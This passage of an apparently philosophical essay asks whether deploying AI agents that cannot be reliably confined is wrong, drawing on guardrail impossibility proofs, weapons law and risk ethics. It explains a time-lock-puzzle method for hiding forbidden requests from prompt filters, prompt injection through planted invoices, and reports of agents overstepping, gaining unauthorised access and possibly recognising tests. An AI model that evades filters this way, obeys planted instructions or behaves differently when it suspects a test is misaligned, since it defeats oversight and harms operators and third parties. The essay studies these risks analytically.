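Mathematics might seem to prove that the fault is universal. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly tell, for every other program, whether it will stop or run for ever. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. He proved that, for any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

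Suppose the company had a perfect checker, which could read any program and report whether it would ever pay an unlisted account. To find out whether a program *P* ever stops, someone could write a new program that runs *P* with its payments blocked, and pays an unlisted account if and only if *P* stops. The checker's report on the new program would then reveal whether *P* stops. This would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible, so there can be no perfect checker.

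Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe, as engineers have done for the core of an operating system. The theorem applies to accounting software as much as to AI agents, so if it made deploying agents wrong, it would make deploying almost any software wrong.

### What the theorem implies for guardrails

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out what such results imply for language models. They define a *guard* as a program that reads a model's prompt and output, then blocks or passes the output. A *policy* is a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, and *exact* if it also passes every permitted one. A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can correctly classify every output as forbidden or permitted.

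Their main theorem concerns a model that can produce every finite string of text. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard can be used to build an algorithm that decides the policy. To classify a string, the algorithm searches for a prompt that makes the model produce it, then checks whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce every string.

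If the policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs, and any guard that lets no forbidden output through blocks infinitely many permitted ones. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on code that would perform a forbidden action when run is undecidable, by Rice's theorem.

Real models stop at a maximum length, so they have only finitely many possible outputs. An exact guard therefore exists in principle, if only as an enormous list. Amer and colleagues prove that no general method can construct these guards from the length limit alone, but this does not make any particular guard impossible or even computationally demanding.

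The theorem also concerns the number of errors, not their frequency, and the outputs that a guard misjudges may be ones that the model almost never produces. For any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a sound guard that blocks permitted outputs less often than that. It passes a large, finite set containing nearly all the permitted outputs the model would produce, and blocks everything else. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate, although no single algorithm can build such a guard for every case.

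A sound guard is enough for confinement. Premise 3 is about agents that do too much, and a guard that wrongly refuses a request still keeps the agent within its scope. The theorem therefore implies only that confinement may prevent some useful work, not that it is impossible. Amer and colleagues warn that refusals can also do harm, for example by withholding a warning that somebody needs. If a guard held back an honest supplier's payment, the supplier might be unable to pay its own staff.

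Actions are easier to control than text. Amer and colleagues use the term *monitor* for a program that observes another program's actions and can stop it before the next one. An exact monitor exists if the forbidden actions form a fixed list and the monitor can observe and stop every action. For example, a bank that pays only listed accounts can recognise a forbidden payment when an agent requests it, without having to predict what the agent will do. A monitor is less useful when the harm lies in the content of a message, such as code for someone else to run.

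Neither a guard nor a monitor can enforce the rule "pay only genuine invoices" from the bill alone, but a human clerk with only the bill would have the same difficulty.

Amer and colleagues do not call for a ban. They write that prohibiting a technology needs further evidence and argument, and warn against using an impossibility theorem "to justify a prohibition it does not entail".

### Prompts that a filter cannot read

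A filter may also fail because it is weaker than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no efficient prompt filter exists. Their proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

To set the puzzle, someone multiplies two large secret prime numbers to get *N*, and picks a starting number *r*. The solver has to square *r*, keep the remainder after dividing by *N*, and then do the same to each new remainder, for *t* squarings in total. Cryptographers believe nobody can shorten the work without knowing the two primes.

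In a toy example, *N* is 33, *r* is 2 and *t* is 10. Ten rounds of squaring, which amount to raising 2 to the power 1,024, give 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can divide 1,024 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and use the remainder, 4, as the power instead. That gives 2⁴ = 16 in one short step.

An attacker can use the puzzle's solution as the key to encrypt a forbidden request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits, which the attacker hides in the wording of an innocent prompt. For example, "small" could stand for 0 and "little" for 1. The model reads the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one, so it must either let the attack through or block harmless prompts as well.

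The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts vary enough to conceal a message, and that the filter runs much faster than the model. The last assumption is realistic, because operators want filters that use little compute. Ball and colleagues add that anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter to do the model's work. They also assume that the filter does not have full access to the model's internal activity while the model runs, so their result does not show how well a probe that reads that activity would work.

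The model in the proof looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds, which Ball and colleagues call contrived behaviour. Their proof shows that such a model could exist, not that any current product behaves this way. But they argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real thefts, including the loss of over $60 million in a 2016 attack on programs running on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. The proof is a good reason not to rely on a weak filter, though it gives no estimate of how often one would fail.

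Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filters that check a model's answers. This one holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model, but only when the harm is difficult to recognise from the answer. They accept that such a filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognise. A payment to an unlisted account is easy to recognise, however well the thief hid the request for it.

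Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that external filters alone cannot make a model safe, and that intelligence and judgement belong together. This goes further than their proofs, which show only that filters fail for some models. An operator may still be able to choose a different model or limit the agent's actions.

The proofs therefore do not establish a universal fault that would support premise 3. The case for a design fault still rests on how language models process text and on the Gray Swan contest, where the models were all vulnerable to planted instructions, though to very different degrees. Whether the fault is serious enough to support premise 3 depends on how high a failure rate the word "reliably" allows.

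### What "reliably" should mean

One violation in every 1,000 tasks may sound acceptable, but an agent can do a great many tasks. If each task has an independent probability *p* of a violation, the chance of completing *n* tasks without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A system that averages one violation per 1,000 tasks has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation in 1,000 tasks. If it averages one per 10,000, the chance over the same 1,000 tasks is about 10 per cent.

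If the invoice agent handled 100,000 bills a year at the lower of these rates, it would average ten violations a year and almost certainly commit at least one. To keep the yearly chance of any violation below 1 per cent, the company would need a rate of about one in 10 million. Testing could hardly confirm such a low rate. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 3/*n*, so the company would need about 30 million realistic trials without a violation.

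"Reliably" cannot sensibly mean "with no violations", because any busy accounts department staffed by people would fail that test too. Amer and colleagues recommend that when a rule cannot be enforced exactly, whoever writes the rule should state a tolerated error rate, the expected pattern of use and the kind of attacker they have in mind.

The severity of violations matters as well as their number. An agent that archives the wrong email once in 100 tasks is less dangerous than one that deletes a live database and its backups once in 10,000. Amer and colleagues combine frequency and severity in a simple formula. If a share *α* of uses comes from attackers, who succeed with probability *σ* and cause a loss of at least *λ* with each success, the expected loss per use is at least *α* × *σ* × *λ*.

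Suppose, as before, that one bill in 10,000 carries a planted instruction, and that 0.2 per cent of these attacks succeed. If each success costs £9,000, the expected loss is at least £0.0018 per bill, or £180 a year for 100,000 bills. A large company could easily absorb that. But the same average could come from a single loss of £9,000 every 50 years, and a small supplier that had to go without £9,000 might not survive. Money also may not make up for some harms, such as the release of someone's medical records.

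A workable definition would be that an operator reliably confines an agent if the agent's violations stay below limits fixed in advance, both in normal use and under attacks the operator should expect. The limits should be stricter where the harm to third parties would be graver. This definition is a reconstruction, and setting the limits would require a moral or political judgement about how much risk one party may impose on another.

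### When copies fail together

The formula for repeated risk assumes that one failure does not make another more likely. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same invoice agent, and each company's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying a thief on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one company a day loses money, and the chance of ten or more losing money on the same day is roughly one in 10 million. If the agents always fail together, there are no losses on most days, but on about one day in 1,000 every company pays a thief. The average loss is the same, but suppliers, banks and the police would find the second pattern much harder to deal with.

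Copies of one model tend to fail on the same inputs because they have the same parameters. A forged bill that deceives one copy will probably deceive many others. Human clerks have different experience and habits, so a bill that fools one may look suspicious to the next.

Failures also cluster in particular circumstances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five in the British exercise. Anthropic's other investigation, by contrast, found very few serious incidents. The company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for incidents as serious as the four cases of unauthorised access. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

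Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, and four in 9.2 million is about one in 2.3 million. Neither figure can be compared with the British result, because Anthropic excluded that incident from its count and the model probably had little opportunity to attack outsiders in most of the records. An operator whose set-up resembles the British exercise should pay more attention to the one-in-five rate than to the average over everything the model does.

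The count of four also depends on how well Anthropic searched. An earlier search of about 141,000 records found only three of the incidents because it missed a set of records from tests with internet access. And since Claude carried out the final review, it may have shared some blind spots with the models it was checking.

### The limits for mines

States have already agreed on numerical limits for failures in one type of weapon. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby-traps, covers remotely delivered mines, which armies scatter by artillery, rocket or aircraft. Its Technical Annex requires manufacturers to design these anti-personnel mines so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up feature that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs out. Together, the two mechanisms must leave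 no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still working after 120 days.

If an army scattered 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 could therefore remain intact after 30 days, and up to ten could still work after 120. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can fail 1 per cent of the time, since 1 per cent of 10 per cent is one in 1,000, so two fairly ordinary mechanisms can together meet a strict limit.

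An operator can combine safeguards in the same way, but only if they fail independently. If a second language model checks the invoice agent's work, the same planted instruction may fool both. A bank's list of permitted accounts is a better backup because it does not depend on how any model reads the invoice.

The figure of one in 1,000 does not apply directly to AI agents. The treaty counts each mine once, whereas an agent could fail at each new task. If the invoice agent committed a violation on one bill in 1,000, that would be 100 violations a year. The limits also concern how long a mine remains dangerous, not whom it injures in the meantime. And an agent's mistakes are usually much less serious than a mine explosion.

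The treaty is more useful as a model of how to set a limit. States accepted that some mines would fail, but specified how many and by when. They made this a design requirement, which engineers can test before anyone uses the weapon. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the government that controls the territory must clear the mines that remain. An operator that accepts a certain number of violations should likewise have to find and correct them.

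Many states later decided that these limits were not strict enough, and their 1997 ban includes mines that destroy themselves.

### Safety that depends on limited ability

An agent may have a good record, as Trinity Large Thinking did in ScopeBench, partly because it is not yet capable of much harm. Similar reasoning appears in a dispute over catastrophic risk from *misalignment*, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

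In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated this risk as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic based the low rating on several claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment would do little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

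In October, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

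Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The review concerns catastrophes, so it is not evidence about how often an agent makes ordinary errors, such as paying the wrong invoice.

It does reveal a weakness in any safety case that relies on what a model cannot do. Such a case weakens as models become more capable, which is what developers are trying to achieve. Eventually the case has to rest on the model's good behaviour or on outside controls, and METR's reviewers thought the evidence for these was much less convincing.

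It may also be hard to tell when that point has arrived. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic lists the possibility of capabilities and propensities changing suddenly as models grow.

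Some newer, more capable models resist planted instructions much better than their predecessors, so an agent may become safer overall even as it becomes able to do more harm. But a safety case based on good behaviour needs evidence that the model behaves equally well when it does not suspect a test. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The company with the invoice agent should therefore ask why its agent has never paid a stranger. If the bank refuses such payments, the company can switch to a more capable model and keep that protection. If the old model lacked the skill to get around the controls, its good record is no evidence that the new model will stay within them.

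## Whether good intentions excuse the operator

The company with the invoice agent wants to pay its suppliers and harm nobody. According to premise 1, these intentions don't excuse the company if it cannot direct the agent or limit its effects. The weapons rule also applies regardless of intention, but it is a legal rule, and premise 1 is a moral claim that needs a moral argument.

### The archer

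Suppose a man in a crowd of 100 people is about to signal an attack that will kill ten people elsewhere. Everyone else in the crowd is innocent. An archer on a roof may shoot the man to prevent the attack, but the archer is blindfolded. The arrow will kill someone in the crowd, and each person is equally likely to be hit, so there is a 99 in 100 chance that an innocent person dies.

If the archer takes off the blindfold and can hit the guilty man 999 times in 1,000, killing a random bystander the other time, each bystander's risk falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 99,000. The archer has the same intention as before and still knows that an innocent person may die. But besides improving the odds, removing the blindfold lets that intention affect who dies. The blindfolded archer's goodwill protected the bystanders no better than a V-2 crew's would.

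Intending harm, foreseeing it and being unable to aim are different things. An archer who shoots a bystander to frighten a guilty man intends the death as a means. An archer who shoots at the guilty man himself does not intend to kill a bystander, but he foresees a chance of it, which is small if he can see and very large if he is blindfolded.

Most agents are closer to the sighted archer. If the invoice agent oversteps on one bill in 4,000, the company's instructions strongly influence where its money goes. But repeated use makes harm likely, since an archer this accurate will kill one innocent person on average in 1,000 shots. Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, which is as if anyone in the crowd could redirect the arrow by shouting. And a careless request can make an agent almost as unreliable as the blindfolded archer. When Ji and colleagues gave agents the vaguest descriptions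 of what to change, those that acted chose the wrong item about three times in four. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for particular agents in particular jobs than for general agents as a class.

### Double effect

Philosophers often discuss well-meant acts that kill people in terms of *double effect*, the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than necessary. The New Catholic Encyclopedia sets four conditions for an act with a good and a bad effect:

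1. The act itself is good or at least morally indifferent.
2. The person does not will the bad effect, and would avoid it if the good effect were possible without it.
3. The bad effect does not produce the good one.
4. The good effect is desirable enough to compensate for the bad one.

The standard example compares two bombers. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will, and the other bombs a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die nearby. Under the doctrine, the first acts wrongly and the second may act permissibly.

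The blindfolded archer meets the first three conditions, since shooting the guilty man is permissible, the archer does not want any bystander to die, and a bystander's death would not stop the attack. Only the fourth condition rules out the shot. The shot has a 1 in 100 chance of saving ten people, so on average it saves a tenth of a life and kills almost one innocent person. But if the attack would kill 10,000 people, the same shot saves 100 lives on average, and the fourth condition might allow it. Premise 1 forbids the shot in both cases. Double effect therefore cannot explain premise 1, because its conditions concern what people intend and how the effects compare, and do not separately require the ability to aim.

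In 1977, the political philosopher Michael Walzer added the requirement that people who foresee harming others accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce that harm. The archer would have to remove the blindfold even if doing so gave the guilty man's friends time to shoot back. Similarly, an operator would have to accept a slower or more expensive agent to protect third parties. But this duty to take care does not settle whether an archer who cannot remove the blindfold may shoot.

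Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher, defended double effect but attacked its misuse. In a 1961 essay quoted in Patheos' *Anscombe on War and Double Effect*, she called killing the innocent the principal wickedness that tempts people at war. She rejected the idea that someone who bombs a whole city can make the civilian deaths accidental by inwardly directing his intention elsewhere.

A defender of premise 1 could extend her criticism to the archer by arguing that someone who shoots blindfolded into a crowd is not really aiming at the guilty man, whatever they tell themselves, and has chosen to hit somebody or other. If that counts as intending to kill whoever the arrow hits, an absolute ban on intentionally killing innocent people would cover it. This argument faces the *problem of closeness*, since philosophers have not agreed on how to separate a harm that belongs to the means from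 one that closely accompanies it. A bystander's death contributes nothing to the archer's plan, which suggests that it is still a side effect. The argument is even less convincing for a company whose agent stays within its scope on 3,999 bills out of 4,000.

Other philosophers doubt that intention affects permissibility at all. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, reports that until about forty years earlier the consensus was that it does. T. M. Scanlon has since argued that a bad intention shows what is wrong with someone's reasoning but does not make an otherwise permissible act wrong. Kamm, in *Failures of Just War Theory*, criticises the ban on intended harm in the doctrine of double effect and describes cases in which even terror bombing would be permissible. E-International Relations' *War and Terrorism* asks whether people who were bound to be killed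 would have any reason to prefer dying as a side effect.

If these critics are right, the operator's good intentions are no excuse, because intentions do not determine whether an act is permissible. This supports the words "whatever one intends" in premise 1. It does not show that using a means that cannot be aimed is wrong, so a defender needs another reason why it is wrong, most naturally the risk to other people.

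### A right not to be put at risk

Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour wrongs the neighbour even if the gun does not fire. This suggests that people have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed. But making toast also puts the neighbour at risk, because the toaster could start a fire. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that chance is itself a violation, and found no principled place to draw the line. Anyone who counts the theft of a penny as a violation has no obvious reason to ignore small probabilities. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that such a right seems untenable unless someone can justify a threshold, because it could otherwise forbid all ordinary activity.

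A simple risk threshold can forbid one act while permitting a far more dangerous one. Suppose people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of death above 1 in 500,000. The sighted archer would violate that right by exposing each of 99 bystanders to a risk of 1 in 99,000. A blindfolded archer shooting into a crowd of a million would not, because each person's risk is only 1 in a million, even though the arrow will almost certainly kill an innocent person.

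*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) proposes a different way of measuring risk. In its example, a player picks one six-chamber revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet, and fires it at a neighbour's head. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, and adding more revolvers could make it lower than the risk from making toast. Yet it would still be right to stop the player by force, and wrong to stop someone making toast.

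Smith's explanation is that the neighbour's death would be a *normal* outcome of the game, however improbable. The bullet has to be in some chamber, and its being in the one that fired would need no special explanation. A death from making toast would need one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith argues that people have a right against an action if harm to them would be a normal, or nearly normal, outcome of it.

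On this view, why an archer misses matters more than how often. If a freak gust of wind blows one arrow in 1,000 off course, a bystander's death is abnormal. But if the bow sends one arrow in 1,000 in a random direction because of how it is made, the bystanders are in the same position as the sleeping neighbour.

Smith does not discuss AI, but a defender of the argument could use his test. Many agents choose each step partly at random from those the model rates as likely. If such an agent pays a stranger, an engineer might say that these agents occasionally do that, without looking for a fault. Outside limits can change whether an outcome needs a special explanation. In one of Smith's examples, someone dumps poison in a river, but high fences and penalties for trespassing keep people away from the water, so any poisoning would need one. If the invoice agent's bank refuses payments to unlisted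 accounts, a payment to a stranger would mean that something had gone wrong at the bank.

However, Smith limits "harm" to physical injury and death, so the right he describes would not cover a supplier's lost money. He also does not treat rights as absolute. He accepts that someone may take another person's medicine without permission to save a life, but denies that a trivial pleasure could justify violating a right.

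John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, bases the right not to be put at risk on autonomy. He argues that a risk can wrong people who never notice it and come to no harm, because it leaves them with fewer safe options, as a trap does when it is laid where they might walk. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, finds this argument unconvincing. A trap closes off a path, but it is harder to say which option a supplier loses when a customer's agent could have misdirected a payment but did not.

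Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from the right not to be exposed to risk and asks when something else may override it, which he calls the *exemption problem*. His answer is that a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair system of shared risks from which the person exposed also benefits. If total benefits only had to exceed total risks, a factory could endanger its neighbours for the profit of people who live far away. But it would be too strict to require that each risk benefit each person exposed to it, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's car journey.

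Under these accounts, third parties have a claim that the operator's good intentions cannot cancel, and the operator must show why the risk is acceptable. None of the accounts supports an absolute ban.

### Recklessness and firm rules

Recklessness is a fault in the person who takes a risk, whereas rights concern the people exposed to it. In American criminal law, people are typically reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on risk compares throwing a brick at someone from a tall building with throwing it without checking whether anyone is below. The second person intends no injury but has still done something seriously wrong.

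The blindfolded archer is reckless when ten lives are at stake, but perhaps not when 10,000 are. The sighted archer is probably not reckless in either case. Recklessness depends on whether the risk is justified, so it cannot support a ban that applies regardless of the benefits.

Haque (2013), in *Killing with Discrimination*, considers an instrumental defence of the ban on indiscriminate weapons, which treats the ban as an indirect way to enforce more basic prohibitions on intentional, unnecessary and disproportionate harm to civilians. A ban without exceptions could save more lives than case-by-case judgement, because commanders who had to weigh costs and benefits each time would tend to exaggerate the value of their own attacks. Lichtenberg, in *War, Innocence, and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses a similar idea from the philosopher George Mavrodes, that sparing civilians is a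 convention that reduces the total carnage.

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate, since they profit from an agent's work and other people bear some of its errors. But a rule that people adopt for its usefulness has to be useful. An army loses little by giving up a weapon it cannot aim, whereas a ban on every agent that its operator cannot reliably confine would also stop a great deal of harmless work. A narrower rule might prevent most of the damage while stopping less of that work. Lichtenberg observes that people usually state the rule against killing civilians without exceptions, but that even some of its serious supporters allow them in emergencies.

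Haque himself argues that it is intrinsically wrong to use a weapon that, by its nature or in a particular situation, is more likely to strike civilians than combatants. This comes closest to the absolute rule in premise 1, but it covers much less. Under it, the blindfolded archer acts wrongly even with 10,000 lives at stake, but the sighted archer does not. An agent would break an equivalent rule only if it were more likely to act on the wrong target than the right one, as the agents with the vaguest instructions were in Ji and colleagues' tests. An operator would soon abandon an agent that behaved like that in ordinary use.

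### Small and reversible mistakes

The weapons rule protects people from being killed, whereas most mistakes by AI agents waste time or money. An archer who used arrows to deliver letters would need much less accuracy, and a letter that reached the wrong person could be sent on.

Some mistakes are grave, however, like the deletion of PocketOS's live database and backups. Once a stranger has read a medical record, the disclosure can't be undone. Small losses also add up when an agent deals with thousands of people.

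Nozick's argument about fear offers a way to separate the cases. He asks why the law does not let people do whatever they like to others so long as they pay full compensation, and part of his answer is that some acts cause fear even when people expect to be compensated. Someone who learns that an attacker may break their arm next month, and will pay $2,000 if he does, will spend the month in dread, but they would not dread their car disappearing for a while if they were promised full compensation for the inconvenience. Nozick thinks this helps to justify prohibiting assault instead of only requiring compensation for it, and he adds that people may also fear humiliation and disgrace despite a promise of payment.

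A late payment is like the borrowed car, provided the supplier can survive the delay, but exposing someone's medical history is more like the broken arm. The objection therefore succeeds against a general ban, but not against a ban on deployments that threaten harms like the broken arm.

### Employees cannot be confined either

Companies hire clerks who sometimes exceed their authority, fall for forged invoices or steal. If it is wrong to use an agent that nobody can fully confine, hiring people seems wrong too. The law allows employment but makes employers pay for much of the damage their staff cause.

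One reply is that people, unlike AI agents, can be punished. A clerk who steals may lose a job or go to prison, and knowing this keeps many clerks honest, but an agent has no career or liberty to lose. Punishment is only one way to influence behaviour, however. Developers can retrain a model, and courts can penalise the company that deployed it. A clerk who steals also bears most of the blame, whereas an operator whose agent exceeds its task cannot pass the blame to anyone inside the system.

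Another reply is that human clerks have better judgement than AI agents. An experienced clerk who receives an odd request to change a supplier's bank account may suspect fraud and phone the supplier, whereas agents have followed planted instructions that a careful person would have noticed. But fraudsters deceive human clerks every day, and the newest models resist planted instructions far better than older ones. The strength of this reply could therefore vary with each job and each new model.

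Speed matters more. A dishonest clerk might enter a few false payments before a colleague noticed, while an agent could make hundreds in the same time. An operator can prevent much of this loss by capping what the agent may spend before somebody checks.

A harder problem is that agents are often copies of one another, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on risk describes the corresponding problem in engineering. If three safety valves are in the same factory hall, one fire can destroy them all. Even if each valve has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing can therefore be higher than the one in a billion that multiplying their individual chances would give.

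These replies justify tighter limits for an agent than for a clerk, but they do not show that hiring the clerk is permissible and deploying the agent is not. Employers also put controls on their staff, such as dividing powers among them, auditing the accounts and withholding the keys to the safe from new recruits. If controls make an agent no more dangerous to third parties than a clerk in the same job, it is hard to see why only the agent would be forbidden.

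### Knives and computers

A knife can cut bread or kill someone, and a computer can run almost any program, but neither is defective for being versatile. A critic may ask why versatility should make a general AI system defective.

The usual reply is that a tool, unlike an agent, does not choose its next step. A knife goes where a hand moves it, so the user's intention directs it. An agent selects its own actions between the user's request and the result, and may base them on text from a stranger. When it pays the wrong person, nobody may have intended that payment or caused it by a slip.

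Ordinary software also does things nobody wanted, so the difference is one of degree. But a bug usually produces the same error under the same conditions, so a tester can find and remove it. An agent may respond differently to two invoices that mean the same thing, and fixing one response may not change the other.

The reply works for overreach and prompt injection, but less well for jailbreaks, where a user deliberately gets the system to do what that user wants. The employee who makes the invoice agent write a phishing email is using it much as a burglar uses a crowbar. The operator may still be at fault for giving the employee access to the agent, but not for deploying something nobody could direct. A system therefore does not resemble a weapon that cannot be aimed merely because it can do many things.

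### Benefits and who receives them

Cars, surgery and factories cause deaths, but people accept them because they are so useful. An agent that paid bills faster and with fewer errors than people might be worth some risk too. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, considers the rights of both those who impose risks and those exposed to them, and a company does have some claim to run its business as it likes.

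Adding up benefits and harms leaves out how they are distributed. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. If a repairman goes in at once, he has a 90 per cent chance of dying. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so about ten deaths can be expected. Sending the repairman in would lead to fewer expected deaths, but Hansson argues that a reasonable person could refuse to place nearly the whole burden on one man.

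Hansson's later paper, *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), first identifies who bears the risk, who benefits and who decides, then looks for troubling combinations. The company with the invoice agent decides to use it and receives most of the benefit, while its suppliers bear part of the risk. The suppliers may gain from faster payment, and many may use similar agents themselves, which would make the arrangement closer to the exchange of risks between drivers. People whose personal details happen to be in the mailbox gain nothing obvious.

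The timing of the judgement also matters. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) discusses whether an action must be justifiable to each person before anyone knows who will be harmed, or afterwards. Before the sighted archer shoots, each bystander might accept a 1 in 99,000 risk to save ten lives. Afterwards, the archer would have to justify the shot to the person dying from it. Requiring justification afterwards takes victims more seriously, but it seems to prohibit many valuable activities that most people think are permissible.

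Benefits can thus justify some risks to third parties, especially when those people share in the benefits, which conflicts with premise 1 as an absolute rule. A defender could keep the rule for unaimable weapons by arguing that killing is a special case, but could then no longer extend it from weapons to accounting software.

### Consent and compensation

If everyone at risk had agreed to the agent, most of the objection would disappear. The company could easily ask its suppliers to agree through a clause in their contracts, but it could not ask everyone who might appear in an email. Requiring everyone's actual consent would also give each person a veto over other people's activities, and Hansson points out that the result would be a society of stalemates. Asking what people would agree to under fair conditions avoids the vetoes, but people differ in how much risk they would accept, so there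 may be no single answer.

Nozick says society can prohibit a risky act, permit it if the person responsible compensates those harmed, or permit it if that person compensates everyone put at risk. The last may be the fairest, but calculating thousands of tiny payments would be extremely expensive, so paying only those harmed is more practical. Endörfer, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, also regards compensation as an important part of any compromise over highly beneficial but risky activities, because banning them outright is often indefensible.

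Compensation suits many of the invoice agent's mistakes. If a thief diverts a payment, the company will normally still owe the supplier and can add interest for the delay. But Nozick raises two difficulties. Compensation that only makes up for a loss gives the victim no share of the other party's gain, which the victim might have demanded if they could have negotiated beforehand. And some people who impose risks cannot afford to pay for the damage. A small firm could easily deploy an agent able to cause losses far larger than the firm's assets, and without insurance its promise to compensate would be worth little.

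### Knowing the failure rate

Smith uses two variations on his examples to test whether intention makes the difference. In the first, a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he plays the 100,000-revolver game on his neighbour. He wants only the toast and may even regret the risk, but he acts almost as badly as someone who enjoys the danger. In the second, a man who does not want toast switches on his toaster, hoping to start a fire that kills his neighbour. His motive is vile, yet Smith thinks the act is plausibly still permissible and that punishing him for it would be cruel.

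If Smith is right, people's intentions have little effect on which risks they may impose, but still affect how much blame they deserve. A company that deploys a dangerous agent to save money deserves less blame than one that hopes the agent will ruin a competitor, even if the suppliers face the same risk.

The operator's knowledge matters separately from its intentions. Suppose the company's tests show that its agent oversteps on one bill in 4,000. The company can no longer call such an event a surprise, and by Smith's account it may bear full responsibility for any harm that is a normal outcome of using the agent. But knowing a failure rate does not automatically make someone reckless. A surgeon who knows that 1 patient in 100 dies during an operation may be right to perform it, because the patient faces a greater danger without it and has agreed. The company is reckless if it knows of a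 substantial risk to others and carries on without a good enough reason, for instance when it could easily have locked the supplier list.

Skipping tests does not usually excuse an operator. A company that never tests its agent has no failure rate to disregard, but it usually knows it is taking a chance, because the weaknesses of AI agents are public knowledge. Similarly, someone who throws a brick off a roof without looking knows that they have not looked. An operator that really has no idea of the risk may still be negligent.

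How much an operator needs to know depends on what is at stake. Hansson gives the example of a man who has checked a revolver and says he knows it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he may reasonably refuse. Similarly, a week of trouble-free trials may be enough for an agent that sorts invoices into folders, but not for one that can empty a bank account.

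Premise 1 is easier to defend in a weaker form: it is wrong to expose other people to serious harm from a means one cannot reliably direct, unless one has reduced the risk as far as one reasonably can and those people either consent or receive a fair share of the benefits. This wording is a reconstruction that combines Walzer's duty to reduce foreseen harm with Hansson's condition of fairness. Good intentions are still no excuse under this version. However, it requires a judgement about each deployment, which an absolute ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

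## Which deployments the argument rules out

How we judge a deployment depends on what we count as the thing deployed. One general model can answer questions in a chat window, pay bills or steer a drone, and the same verdict probably doesn't suit all three.

### The model or the whole system

We should judge the model together with the limits placed on it. The law of war treats weapons in much the same way. Markham and Schmitt's reasoning implies that the same bomb could one day be unlawful without a guidance kit and lawful with one. Tests of AI agents also support this approach, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped far more often inside Claude Code than inside OpenHands.

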